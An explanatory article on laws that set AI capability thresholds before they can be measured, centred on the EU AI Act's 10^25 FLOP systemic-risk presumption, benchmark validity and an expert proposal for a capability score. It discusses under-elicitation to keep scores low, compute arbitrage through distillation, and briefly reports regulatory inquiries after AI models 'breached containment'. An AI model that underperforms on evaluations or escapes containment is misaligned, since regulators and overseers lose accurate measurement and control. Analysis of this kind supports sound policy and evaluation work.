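# Capability thresholds written into law before they can be measured

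## How a law can set a threshold before anyone can measure it

Some laws attach duties to a property that nobody can yet measure reliably, and leave a regulator, a standards body or the regulated firms to develop a way to measure it later. Legislators have done this with fast computers, voting machines, nanomaterials, hormone-disrupting chemicals and the user counts of online platforms, and in the 2020s they began to do it with artificial intelligence. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a law attaches duties to an AI model or its developer.

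The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains a clear example. It puts extra duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", as judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". These include "indicators and benchmarks", but the article doesn't list any. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method.) The Act's definition doesn't help a tester much either. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) analyses Article 3(64), under which a model must equal or surpass the recorded abilities of its most advanced rivals, so a developer would first have to know how those abilities had been recorded.

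### The property, the instrument and the number

A working threshold needs a property relevant to the law's purpose, such as what a model can do. It also needs a measuring instrument, meaning an agreed procedure that turns what a thing does or contains into a score, and a cut-off number on that scale.

A legislature can fix a property, an instrument or a number without fixing the other two. EU lawmakers fixed a property when they wrote "high impact capabilities" into law. A statute would fix only an instrument if it ordered every developer to run a certain test and publish the score, but set no pass mark and didn't say what the test was for. A statute that allowed AI systems a failure rate of one in a million would fix a number, but not define what counts as a failure or how to count failures.

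Different people should arguably set the threshold and work out how to measure it. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) treat the acceptable level of risk as a value judgement that a public authority should make openly, and whether a given system stays within it as a matter for statistical testing. In aviation, a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most 10<sup>-9</sup> per working hour, and certification standards govern how a manufacturer demonstrates its safety. For AI, they write, "the measuring instrument is missing". They are mainly concerned with AI that makes decisions in areas such as lending, policing and driving. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) similarly reports that no official document, from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment to its 2025 guidelines, sets out a specific method for calculating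 risk.

Setting a threshold before anyone can measure it differs from the more familiar practice of requiring what nobody can yet do. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from cars of the 1975 model year to be at least 90 per cent below 1970 levels, a requirement restated in the Environmental Protection Agency head's ruling, *Decision of the Administrator* (1973). Lawmakers knew that the technology did not exist, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program* by MECA, the emission-control industry's association. Economists call such laws technology-forcing. Congress let firms choose how to comply, and they could develop a device or license one, according to Equitable Growth (2016).

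The engineer Eugène Houdry had built a rudimentary catalytic converter by the late 1950s, although the EPA lists catalysts among the technologies "not known in 1970". According to Live Science, carmakers seriously pursued a mass-market version only after the Act passed.

Congress could set the 1975 limit as a number, which EBSCO's summary gives as ten per cent of the emissions allowable for 1970 models, because engineers could already measure exhaust emissions. A manufacturer could find out whether its car had failed and by how much. When five companies, including Ford and General Motors, applied to the EPA to suspend the 1975 standards, they knew what limit they were seeking relief from. By contrast, a developer faced with a threshold of "high impact capabilities" may be unable to find out whether it has any obligations.

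### Who supplies the measure, and what applies until then

The regulator is the obvious body to supply the missing detail. EU law lets the Commission adopt two kinds of act, delegated and implementing. A delegated act supplements or amends non-essential parts of a law, and the European Parliament or the Council of member-state governments may object to it. Article 51 provides for delegated acts to amend its thresholds and supplement its benchmarks and indicators as technology changes. An implementing act is also binding, but it can only apply a law uniformly, not add to it or alter it. For the EU's list of banned airlines, for example, the parent law sets the criteria for a ban, and the Commission applies them to particular carriers through implementing acts.

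A law can instead leave the technical details to a standards body. In the EU, a harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. This applies, for example, to toys built to the toy-safety standard EN 71. Toymakers don't have to use the standard, but those who don't must show that their toys are safe some other way.

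Developers may also write the measure themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One is the ability to help people with basic technical training create and deploy biological or chemical weapons. To test for it, an evaluator might have novices simulate the core steps with and without the model and compare their success rates. Developers know their models best, but they also have the most to lose from a high score.

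If none of these has supplied a measure, a court decides whether a developer's tools were "appropriate", after the event and one case at a time.

Until there is a way to measure the property, a legislature has several options. It can leave the duty in the law but unenforceable. It can postpone the start date until the measurement method is ready, as the EU has done for high-risk AI. Or it can use a proxy, an easier quantity to measure that stands in for the property. For AI the usual proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a paper on benchmarks and EU compliance, describes training compute as a proxy for a model's "potential impact and advanced capabilities".

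The AI Act ties this proxy to a rebuttable presumption, a legal conclusion that follows from a stated fact unless the affected party disproves it. A model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations, is presumed to have high impact capabilities, and a developer who disagrees has to make the argument. A legislature can also set a provisional threshold, which applies only until somebody adopts a better criterion. Many provisional thresholds use proxies, but a threshold that uses a proxy can also be meant to last.

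### When an instrument is ready for legal use

A test that serves researchers well can still be unfit to decide who owes legal duties. Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures, matters most. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Any link between these parts can fail. For instance, problems from an exam that forbids calculators contain numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score on them would not predict performance on larger numbers.

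Bean and colleagues used a team of 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the articles, 78.2 per cent defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The limited use of uncertainty estimates and statistical tests would trouble a lawyer most, because a dispute over a threshold is likely to involve a small difference.

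*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) shows that when standard statistical methods extract a common factor from many benchmark scores, that factor tends to become a proxy for model size. A legislature that replaced training compute with a composite score of this kind might therefore end up with a measure close to the old one. The problem may be fixable, since Kearns built a model that separates scale from capability, and it predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the existing scaling-law approach did.

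Pretraining loss, another candidate, errs in the opposite direction. It measures how well a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies pace their work by common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for rival Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't account for the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, among other things. Models with similar loss can therefore differ widely in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

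A test used in law must also be repeatable, so that two competent testers get the same answer for the same model. But Levy and Perl cite experiments in which trivial changes to the prompt made leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 per cent. Even a careful measure can give an unreliable score for a single model. The evaluation group METR publishes a "time horizon" for each model, the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), varied the assumptions about those human times and found that the speed at which horizons double changed by less than ten per cent. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A model with a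 measured horizon of eight hours might then have a true horizon anywhere from three and a half to eighteen hours. Researchers studying the trend can tolerate that uncertainty, but it is too large for a law that sets its threshold at eight hours.

Equal jumps on the time-horizon scale can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. If a legislator set the threshold at "ten times above today's models", the improvement needed to reach it would depend heavily on the starting point.

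A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the top that it no longer separates them, which makes it unusable for a threshold defined by the most advanced models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A benchmark may therefore pass every other check when a legislature adopts it and be useless by the time the law's duties begin.

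Finally, the instrument must be hard to game. Companies usually want high benchmark scores, but a company that would incur duties above a line has a reason to score low. It can do so by under-elicitation, which means testing a model in a way that brings out less than it can do. This also happens by accident. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately crude example for pretraining loss. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its measured loss would be infinite, which would rate it as hopelessly weak. They expect subtler versions, and conclude that society must either trust the companies or employ auditors who can read the training algorithms and data.

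### Legislating early or waiting

No AI capability test clearly meets all of these conditions, so a legislature that insists on them will have to wait. Collingridge (1980) makes the classic argument against waiting in *The social control of technology*. His argument, known as Collingridge's dilemma, is that people can still change a technology's course while it is young but do not yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, it is too entrenched to change easily. He lists competition, lead times and scale among the causes of entrenchment, and all three are plain to see in the AI industry. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later assessment in the *UCLA Law Review*, finds that the tension between knowledge and control is deeper than he stated.

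Collingridge wanted decisions that people could reverse and correct, and did not conclude that governments should regulate early and hard. Larsen and colleagues make a similar case for a limit on pretraining loss. They consider the limit incomplete and open to gaming, but argue that adopting it would create a baseline that people could amend as its faults appeared.

Another argument for acting early is that a legal duty may push somebody to build the missing instrument, as the Clean Air Act pushed carmakers to develop the catalytic converter. The analogy is limited because carmakers had to solve their problem to keep selling cars. AI developers whose duties depend on a test that does not exist are better off without the test, unless the rules that apply in the meantime are worse for them. A strict proxy therefore gives them a reason to help build a more accurate test, but an unenforceable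 duty does not.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) provides the best-known framework for weighing the case for waiting. It defines a rule as a legal command whose content is set before people act, such as a speed limit, and a standard as one whose content is set afterwards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. (These are not technical standards.) Rules typically take more effort to create, but standards take more effort to use because people must interpret them when deciding how to act, and an adjudicator must interpret them again later. People are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out how it applies to them.

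In these terms "high impact capabilities" is a standard and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is a rule. The rule is easy to apply, but it is what Kaplow calls over- and underinclusive, because it catches some models that used a lot of compute to little effect and misses some capable ones that used less. A legislature has to work out a rule only once, while firms and courts have to interpret a standard each time they apply it, so a rule is most useful when there are many cases. Frontier AI has few developers, which favours leaving the threshold vague until research has made a good rule easier to write.

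The comparison is weaker in one respect, though. A driver unsure about reasonable care can pay a lawyer for a fair prediction, but when no instrument exists to measure a capability, neither the developer nor the court can get a reliable answer. Waiting for the science is therefore sensible only if a tolerable rule applies in the meantime.

### Legal uncertainty, lock-in and arbitrage

Setting a threshold before anyone can measure it creates three risks, which can be used to judge how well such a law has worked. One is legal uncertainty, where a firm or an official cannot tell in advance whether a duty applies or what would satisfy it. A cautious firm may then take on duties it does not have, while a bold one may ignore duties it does have. Legislators use a proxy because it reduces this uncertainty immediately.

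Lock-in occurs when a measure or number stays in use after it has stopped fitting its purpose, because law, contracts or equipment depend on it. It is Collingridge's entrenchment applied to the rule itself. The AI Act's drafters foresaw this problem. Article 51 lets officials amend the thresholds to reflect changes such as algorithmic improvements, which let a developer build a more capable model with the same number of operations, but this helps only if officials act in time.

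Regulatory arbitrage means changing a product, a measurement or a location to fall outside a rule without changing what the rule is meant to control. A limit on pretraining loss would encourage it. Lorica reports that Anthropic worries companies would respond by getting more out of reinforcement learning, which the limit does not cover. Such moves can be hard to tell from ordinary engineering. A company might train its model for an objective other than predicting the next word, or change how it splits text into units, and Larsen and colleagues concede that it may be "genuinely quite unclear" whether that counts as gaming the limit.

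## The EU AI Act's class of models with systemic risk

The AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" more heavily than any other class of models. Lawmakers defined the class by a verbal test and a provisional numerical threshold, and told the European Commission to improve both. Developers of these models have had to meet the class's duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them for breaches since 2 August 2026. For now, classification depends almost entirely on the threshold, because nobody has settled how to apply the verbal test.

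### A definition tied to the frontier

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the two definitions on which the class depends. Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if its capabilities match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk is one that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the companies that build on a model. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

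The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve, without any new legal act. Suppose the best model on the market completes half of a set of hard programming tasks. A new model that matches it has high-impact capabilities. If the best model a year later completes nine tenths of the tasks, a new model that completes half of them does not.

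The Commission reads the definition the same way. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the duties began, it writes that it expects the level to change over time and does not take it to mean "a fixed level of capabilities". An earlier question-and-answer page, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, supports watching the newest models because they push the state of the art and may therefore pose novel risks. That is a sensible aim, but it differs from keeping control of a dangerous ability once many models have it, because a model that could help someone make a weapon does not become safer when more capable models are released.

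The definition also doesn't specify how many models count as "the most advanced", or how to treat a model that leads in programming but trails in biology. It is unclear which models' recorded capabilities count. A company's unreleased models probably don't raise the threshold, because Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

### Two routes into the class

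Under Article 51(1), a general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts.

Only the capability route has a numerical threshold, the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training compute above which the presumption applies. The drafters made modest claims for this number. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and the threshold as "initial", to be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks. (A recital is a passage in a law's preamble that explains its purpose.)

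Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" update the thresholds and benchmarks by delegated act, so it has a duty as well as a power. But the duty applies only "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission judges when that is. The wording is slightly odd, because it refers to thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2, although paragraph 1 contains no number, and to supplementing benchmarks that the Act never lists. The Commission would in effect be creating the first benchmarks. Recital 111 sets a demanding standard for them, since the tools and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

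For the Commission's own decisions, Annex XIII supplies seven criteria, which the unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full. They are:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy use;
- the types of input and output, with biological sequences as an example;
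- benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy and access to tools;
- reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users established in the Union;
- the number of registered end users.

The annex doesn't weight these criteria or set a pass mark for the benchmarks. The Commission can therefore designate a model based on an overall judgement, which gives officials flexibility but makes designation hard for developers to predict.

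*Article 90* allows the panel to send an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. But the paragraph on designation on the European Commission's *Article 52* page mentions only alerts about a concrete risk. If the panel reported only that a model was as capable as the most advanced models, the Commission might have to act on its own initiative.

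### Counting to 10<sup>25</sup>

A developer can estimate training compute with a short formula, which the European Commission gives for large language models of the common "dense" type, where every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the fragments of words a model splits text into. The factor of six counts the operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and about four to work out how the parameter should change.

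Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is below the threshold. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 6 × (405 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15.6 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. The smaller model would cross the threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

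Developers can also estimate training compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. One of the Commission's worked examples assumes chips that peak at 989 trillion operations per second and run at half that speed. At this rate, 10,000 chips reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a little over three weeks.

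Deciding which operations to count is harder than the arithmetic. Recital 111 includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, and the Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer has a model write 100 practice examples and keeps the best ten for training, the developer counts the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. Safety testing doesn't count, and neither do failed experiments that contributed only to the staff's knowledge.

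A more important exclusion concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "parent". The compute used to train the parent does not count towards the student's total, so the student can gain much of the parent's ability and still stay below the threshold. The developer may have chosen distillation simply because small models are cheaper to run, so this kind of regulatory arbitrage is hard to prove.

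The Commission had advice on these questions from a pool of 15 outside experts, which its Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran from September 2024 to June 2025. The JRC published their studies, which do not represent Commission policy. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed counting by default all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions based on clear criteria. They also warned that any definition creates an incentive to design models that comply technically but defeat its purpose. To catch false reports, they proposed requiring developers to submit estimates by both methods and investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute.

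The Commission accepts an estimate of training compute if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30 per cent. It asks for the figure to two significant digits, but a model reported at anywhere between about 7.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations could be on either side of the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold. A capability test would still involve far more uncertainty.

The bigger weakness is the link between training compute and capability. Erben and colleagues consider compute the best available proxy, because developers can estimate it before training and outsiders can check it. But they report that its correlation with capability has weakened. Some newer systems, such as OpenAI's o1, become more capable by doing more computation while answering a question, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

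### Notification, rebuttal and duties

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that its model will meet it. Since companies allocate chips and money in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the two weeks begin then, possibly months before anyone can test the finished model.

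Erben and colleagues thought that developers would typically be certain, one to three weeks before the final pre-training run, that they would cross the threshold. They saw limited value in notice that early for assessing risk, because there is no trained model to examine. They recommended that developers make further submissions after training and again once the model is final.

A developer can contest the classification in its notification by arguing, under Article 52(2), that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, it can show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The developer must produce the evidence, and the European Commission will assess whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission wants actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises developers to add details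 of the model's architecture, data and training. It will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

The lack of a way to measure capability hurts developers most when they have to show that a model falls short of the frontier. The developer of a model at 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has to do this, but no official list names the benchmarks to use, the rival models to compare with or the size of gap that suffices. If the model is still in training, the developer has to rely on a forecast.

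A developer that contests the presumption must still meet the duties while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end on the date it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

An ageing model has no equally clear way out of the class. If the Commission designated the model, its developer can request reassessment after six months by giving new and detailed reasons. Article 52 does not offer this procedure to the developer of a model that entered the class through the presumption and later fell behind its rivals. A model may therefore remain in the class after it stops meeting the definition, which rises as the most advanced models improve.

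According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, where testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse. These developers also lose the Act's exemptions from documentation duties for open-source models. They can follow the voluntary Code of Practice or show that they comply in another way. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

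The Act requires developers to run rigorous capability tests only once a model is in the class, when the Act already presumes it to be highly capable. The developer of a model below the compute threshold has no such duty to test it.

### General-purpose models and modified models

Under the Act, only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk, and lawmakers didn't specify how to measure generality either. Article 3(63) refers to "significant generality" and the competent performance of a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission judged it infeasible to list those tasks and again relied on training compute. Its guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train and can generate language, images from text, or video from text.

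The figure comes from a recital that suggests a billion parameters as a sign of generality. The Commission estimated the compute used to train eight widely used models of roughly that size, and its estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> to 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup>. It had proposed a different value in its public consultation but changed it after deciding that several of its examples were unrepresentative because they were research models from academic and non-profit groups.

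Unlike 10<sup>25</sup>, the 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP figure is only an indicator. A speech-transcription model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP can generate text, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A model trained with less than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP is general-purpose if it can handle a wide range of tasks. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

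The Commission used compute a third time for companies that modify somebody else's model. In principle, such a company takes on a developer's duties if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If it did, and the original had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version has high-impact capabilities too.

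For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third is about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so a company could use more compute than the threshold for a new model before the indicator applied. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a third of 10<sup>25</sup>, or 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A company that knows the figure can therefore do nearly four times as much training before the indicator applies.

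The Commission defends a relative threshold by arguing that the same amount of extra data takes more compute in a larger model. That makes the rule fair between large and small models, but it doesn't show that a smaller modification is harmless. Another study in the JRC's collection proposes identifying new models by changes in their behaviour, which is closer to the Act's purpose but harder to check. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet its criterion and calls the rule forward-looking.

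### What happens below the line

Training a text model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so the presumption does not apply. If clever training nevertheless makes the model as capable as the best on the market, it has high-impact capabilities by definition. On the European Commission's reading, it belongs to the class from the moment it reaches that level, and its developer owes the duties that come with the class.

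Whether the developer must report the model is less clear. Article 52(1) requires notification when a model meets the capability condition and doesn't mention compute. But the Commission's guidelines tie notification to the presumption, which uses compute in place of capability. According to a footnote, until a delegated act changes the thresholds or adds benchmarks, only two things can trigger notification: crossing the compute threshold, or modifying a high-impact model beyond the one-third line. The Commission's FAQ calls the capability condition the "compute threshold condition".

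If officials found the model, the Commission could still designate it under the criteria in Annex XIII, and the duties would apply from the day it told the developer. It could also treat the developer's silence as a failure to notify. The duties would then date back to when the model met the condition, and a fine could follow. A developer that had relied on the footnote would have a good defence against a fine, but the footnote cannot bind a court.

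ESM3, a model that generates proteins, took about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. That is a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold and ten times the compute level in the Commission's indicator for general-purpose models. ESM3 is not a general-purpose model on that indicator, because it works with protein sequences and structures and does not generate ordinary language, or images or video from text. The guidelines also exclude models that simulate weather or other physical systems.

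If ESM3 is not a general-purpose model, neither route in Article 51 can apply to it, because both cover only general-purpose models. The Commission couldn't designate it even if it turned out to be able to design dangerous proteins. Annex XIII does list biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider, which can matter for a general-purpose model that also handles biological data. For a specialised model, the Commission would first have to argue that designing many kinds of protein amounts to a wide range of distinct tasks. The guidelines permit that argument in exceptional cases but do not encourage it.

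### Whether capability is enough

The Act also supports two readings of how capability relates to risk. Under the first, a model belongs to the class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and nobody has to show that it poses a risk. Under the second, systemic risk is a separate condition, and capability is only evidence of it.

The wording of Article 51(1) supports the first reading. A model "shall be classified" as having systemic risk if it meets "any" of the conditions, one of which is having high-impact capabilities. Recital 111 similarly treats a model with these capabilities as presenting systemic risks. The criteria in Annex XIII concern size, ability and reach, so even designation does not seem to require proof of a particular harm.

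The case for the second reading starts with Article 3(65), which requires a systemic risk to have a significant impact on the EU market. A model could equal the best in the world and still have few users and no foreseeable way of causing widespread harm. Article 52(2) appears to allow for this, since a developer whose model meets the capability condition can argue that the model presents no systemic risk. The European Commission also accepts that highly capable models only "typically" present such risks.

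The provisions fit together best if capability creates a presumption of systemic risk that the developer can try to rebut, so the Commission doesn't have to prove the risk. A rebuttal would rarely succeed, because the Commission refuses to consider safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, when it decides whether a model belongs in the class. The developer can count those filters towards its duty to mitigate risk, but to escape the class it would have to show that the model's own characteristics make it harmless despite its abilities.

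A sufficiently good benchmark could settle which models are in the class only if capability alone is enough to qualify. If risk is a separate condition, the Commission also needs a way to judge reach and harm.

### Whether to raise the line

In an early question-and-answer page, the European Commission estimated that training a model at the threshold would cost tens of millions of euros and wrote that only "a handful of companies" were developing such models. In an April article for the regulatory news service MLex, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) described the threshold as a relic of 2023 and reported that tens of models would probably pass it in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

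Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a figure also used in American rules. They argued that the lower figure would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They thought it might be reasonable, though, if lawmakers wanted to cover a broader range of models. They also suggested reviewing the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it covers, how capabilities have grown and how much more efficient training has become.

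Their report explains why the experts could not settle the matter on technical grounds. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Limited staff and society's growing resilience to familiar models are reasons to raise it. The choice depends on whether the law should track the newest models or cover every model above some level of danger. Article 3(64) supports tracking the newest models, and so a higher threshold. But a model that reaches the frontier with little compute also has high-impact capabilities under that article, and a higher threshold would miss more such models.

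Raising the threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would remove the presumption of systemic risk from the 405-billion-parameter model, which was trained with 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. This would spare its developer pointless work if the model is outdated. But if it still matches the most capable models, the Commission would have to find it and designate it.

Raising the threshold therefore shifts the burden of correcting mistakes from developers to officials. If the threshold is too low, the developer of a harmless model has to rebut the presumption and meet the duties in the meantime. If it is too high, officials have to identify the dangerous models it misses. Developers know more about their own models than officials do, which favours keeping the threshold low and making rebuttal easier. The Commission could make rebuttal easier without a capability score, for example by announcing that it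 will normally accept the arguments of a developer whose model trails the leading models by a stated margin on several named benchmarks. It would still have to choose those benchmarks.

Erben and colleagues also considered a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as one tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If the largest run grew from 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the threshold would rise from 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup>. This would prevent lock-in and suit a definition tied to the frontier. However, one company's enormous training run could release its rivals from their duties, and the Commission would need reliable figures from companies that rarely publish them.

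### The position in December 2026

The European Commission's consolidated text of Article 51, current to 27 July 2026, still contains the original 10<sup>25</sup> presumption and no list of benchmarks. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended other parts of the AI Act, did not change the article. No delegated act appears to have changed the threshold or added a capability test since.

The Commission seems to have expected to revise the compute threshold before replacing it. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an internal note seen by MLex, a review of the threshold was among the year's priorities, but work on the criteria for systemic risk was not. The JRC's outside experts have proposed a capability score, but their proposal has no legal force.

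Article 52(6) also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have confirmed the designation of any model on capability alone. Its enforcement so far has concerned how companies manage risk. *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, a Commission notice of 25 November 2026, mentions no designation, but it refers to the first enforcement actions and to requests for information that officials sent to OpenAI and Anthropic after models breached containment.

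The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission has not yet requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. The Commission points developers to the Code of Practice instead, but following the code does not give them the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would. Even a harmonised standard would mainly help developers meet their duties. It could standardise their tests, but the Commission would still need to decide what score puts a model in the systemic-risk class.

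The people who might do this work have only recently started. The evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If thirty models are above the threshold, that is about one person per model, not counting the work of finding capable models below it. The Commission appointed the scientific panel only in June 2026, ten months after the duties began. When the panel met in Brussels on 23 November, its members were still deciding the scope of their first work on evaluations.

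## The benchmark test that experts proposed for the EU

The fullest attempt to build the missing test is *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which combines several benchmark results into one capability score and compares it with a cut-off. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren developed the method as members of the Joint Research Centre's (JRC's) expert pool, and it is not Commission policy. They don't claim that the score would be an "appropriate" tool for classifying models under Article 51, a question they treat as outside the scope of their work, and they advise officials to keep any policy flexible enough to adopt a better method later.

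### Four results, one score

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a table of benchmark results contains a lot of repetition. Principal component analysis (PCA) condenses the table. If you plot a class of pupils on a graph, with physics marks along the bottom and maths marks up the side, the points form a long, thin cloud, because pupils who are good at one subject tend to be good at the other. PCA finds the line that runs along the length of the cloud, and each pupil's position on that line becomes a single score. The score captures most of the differences between pupils, but it leaves out how far each one lies to the side of the line, for instance because she is much better at physics than at maths. The same procedure works with more subjects, or with AI models and benchmarks.

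Ruan and colleagues applied PCA to language models in 2024. They found that three principal components accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in benchmark results, and that the resulting measure of capability rose with the logarithm of training compute.

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has over 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, according to Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* page. GPQA-diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. Experts with PhDs answer 65 per cent of them correctly, while skilled non-experts answer only 34 per cent even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page. MATH-level-5 has 1,324 hard problems from mathematics competitions, as described in Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*, and HumanEval has programming problems. The other two, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, test models as agents that carry out software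 and machine-learning projects. Because these two cost more to run, a regulator would use only part of each.

A benchmark qualifies for the basket if people in the field generally accept it, it tests general ability or a skill that the others don't cover, and it is public and not yet saturated. As a rule of thumb, running it should also cost no more than $1,000 and take one skilled person no more than three days.

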